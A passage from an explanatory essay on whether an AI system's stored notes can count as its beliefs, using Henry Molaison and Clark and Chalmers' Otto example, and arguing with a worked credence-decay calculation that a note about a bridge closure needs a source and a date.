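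A short-lived belief can still be a belief. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He could still follow a conversation, and nobody doubts that he believed things during it. But short-lived beliefs influence less of what a person does. Ruth's belief about the bridge lasts, so it affects which way she drives tomorrow as well as what she says today.

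Developers can make up for this by giving a system a file of notes that it reads in later conversations. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts it. By the same standard, a note that an assistant reliably retrieves and acts on could be part of what it believes. A note that it never opens would be more like the closure order in the council's filing cabinet.

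Notes also bring back the problem of a system relying on its own words. If the file contains only "The bridge is closed", a later instance can't tell whether an earlier one saw this through a camera or made it up. Seeing it through a camera would justify a credence of 0.95, but an invented claim would justify only 0.5. Even a good observation becomes less reliable with time. If the bridge switches between open and closed each night with probability 0.1, a credence of 0.95 on Monday should fall to about 0.68 by Friday. A note about the bridge therefore needs a source and a date.
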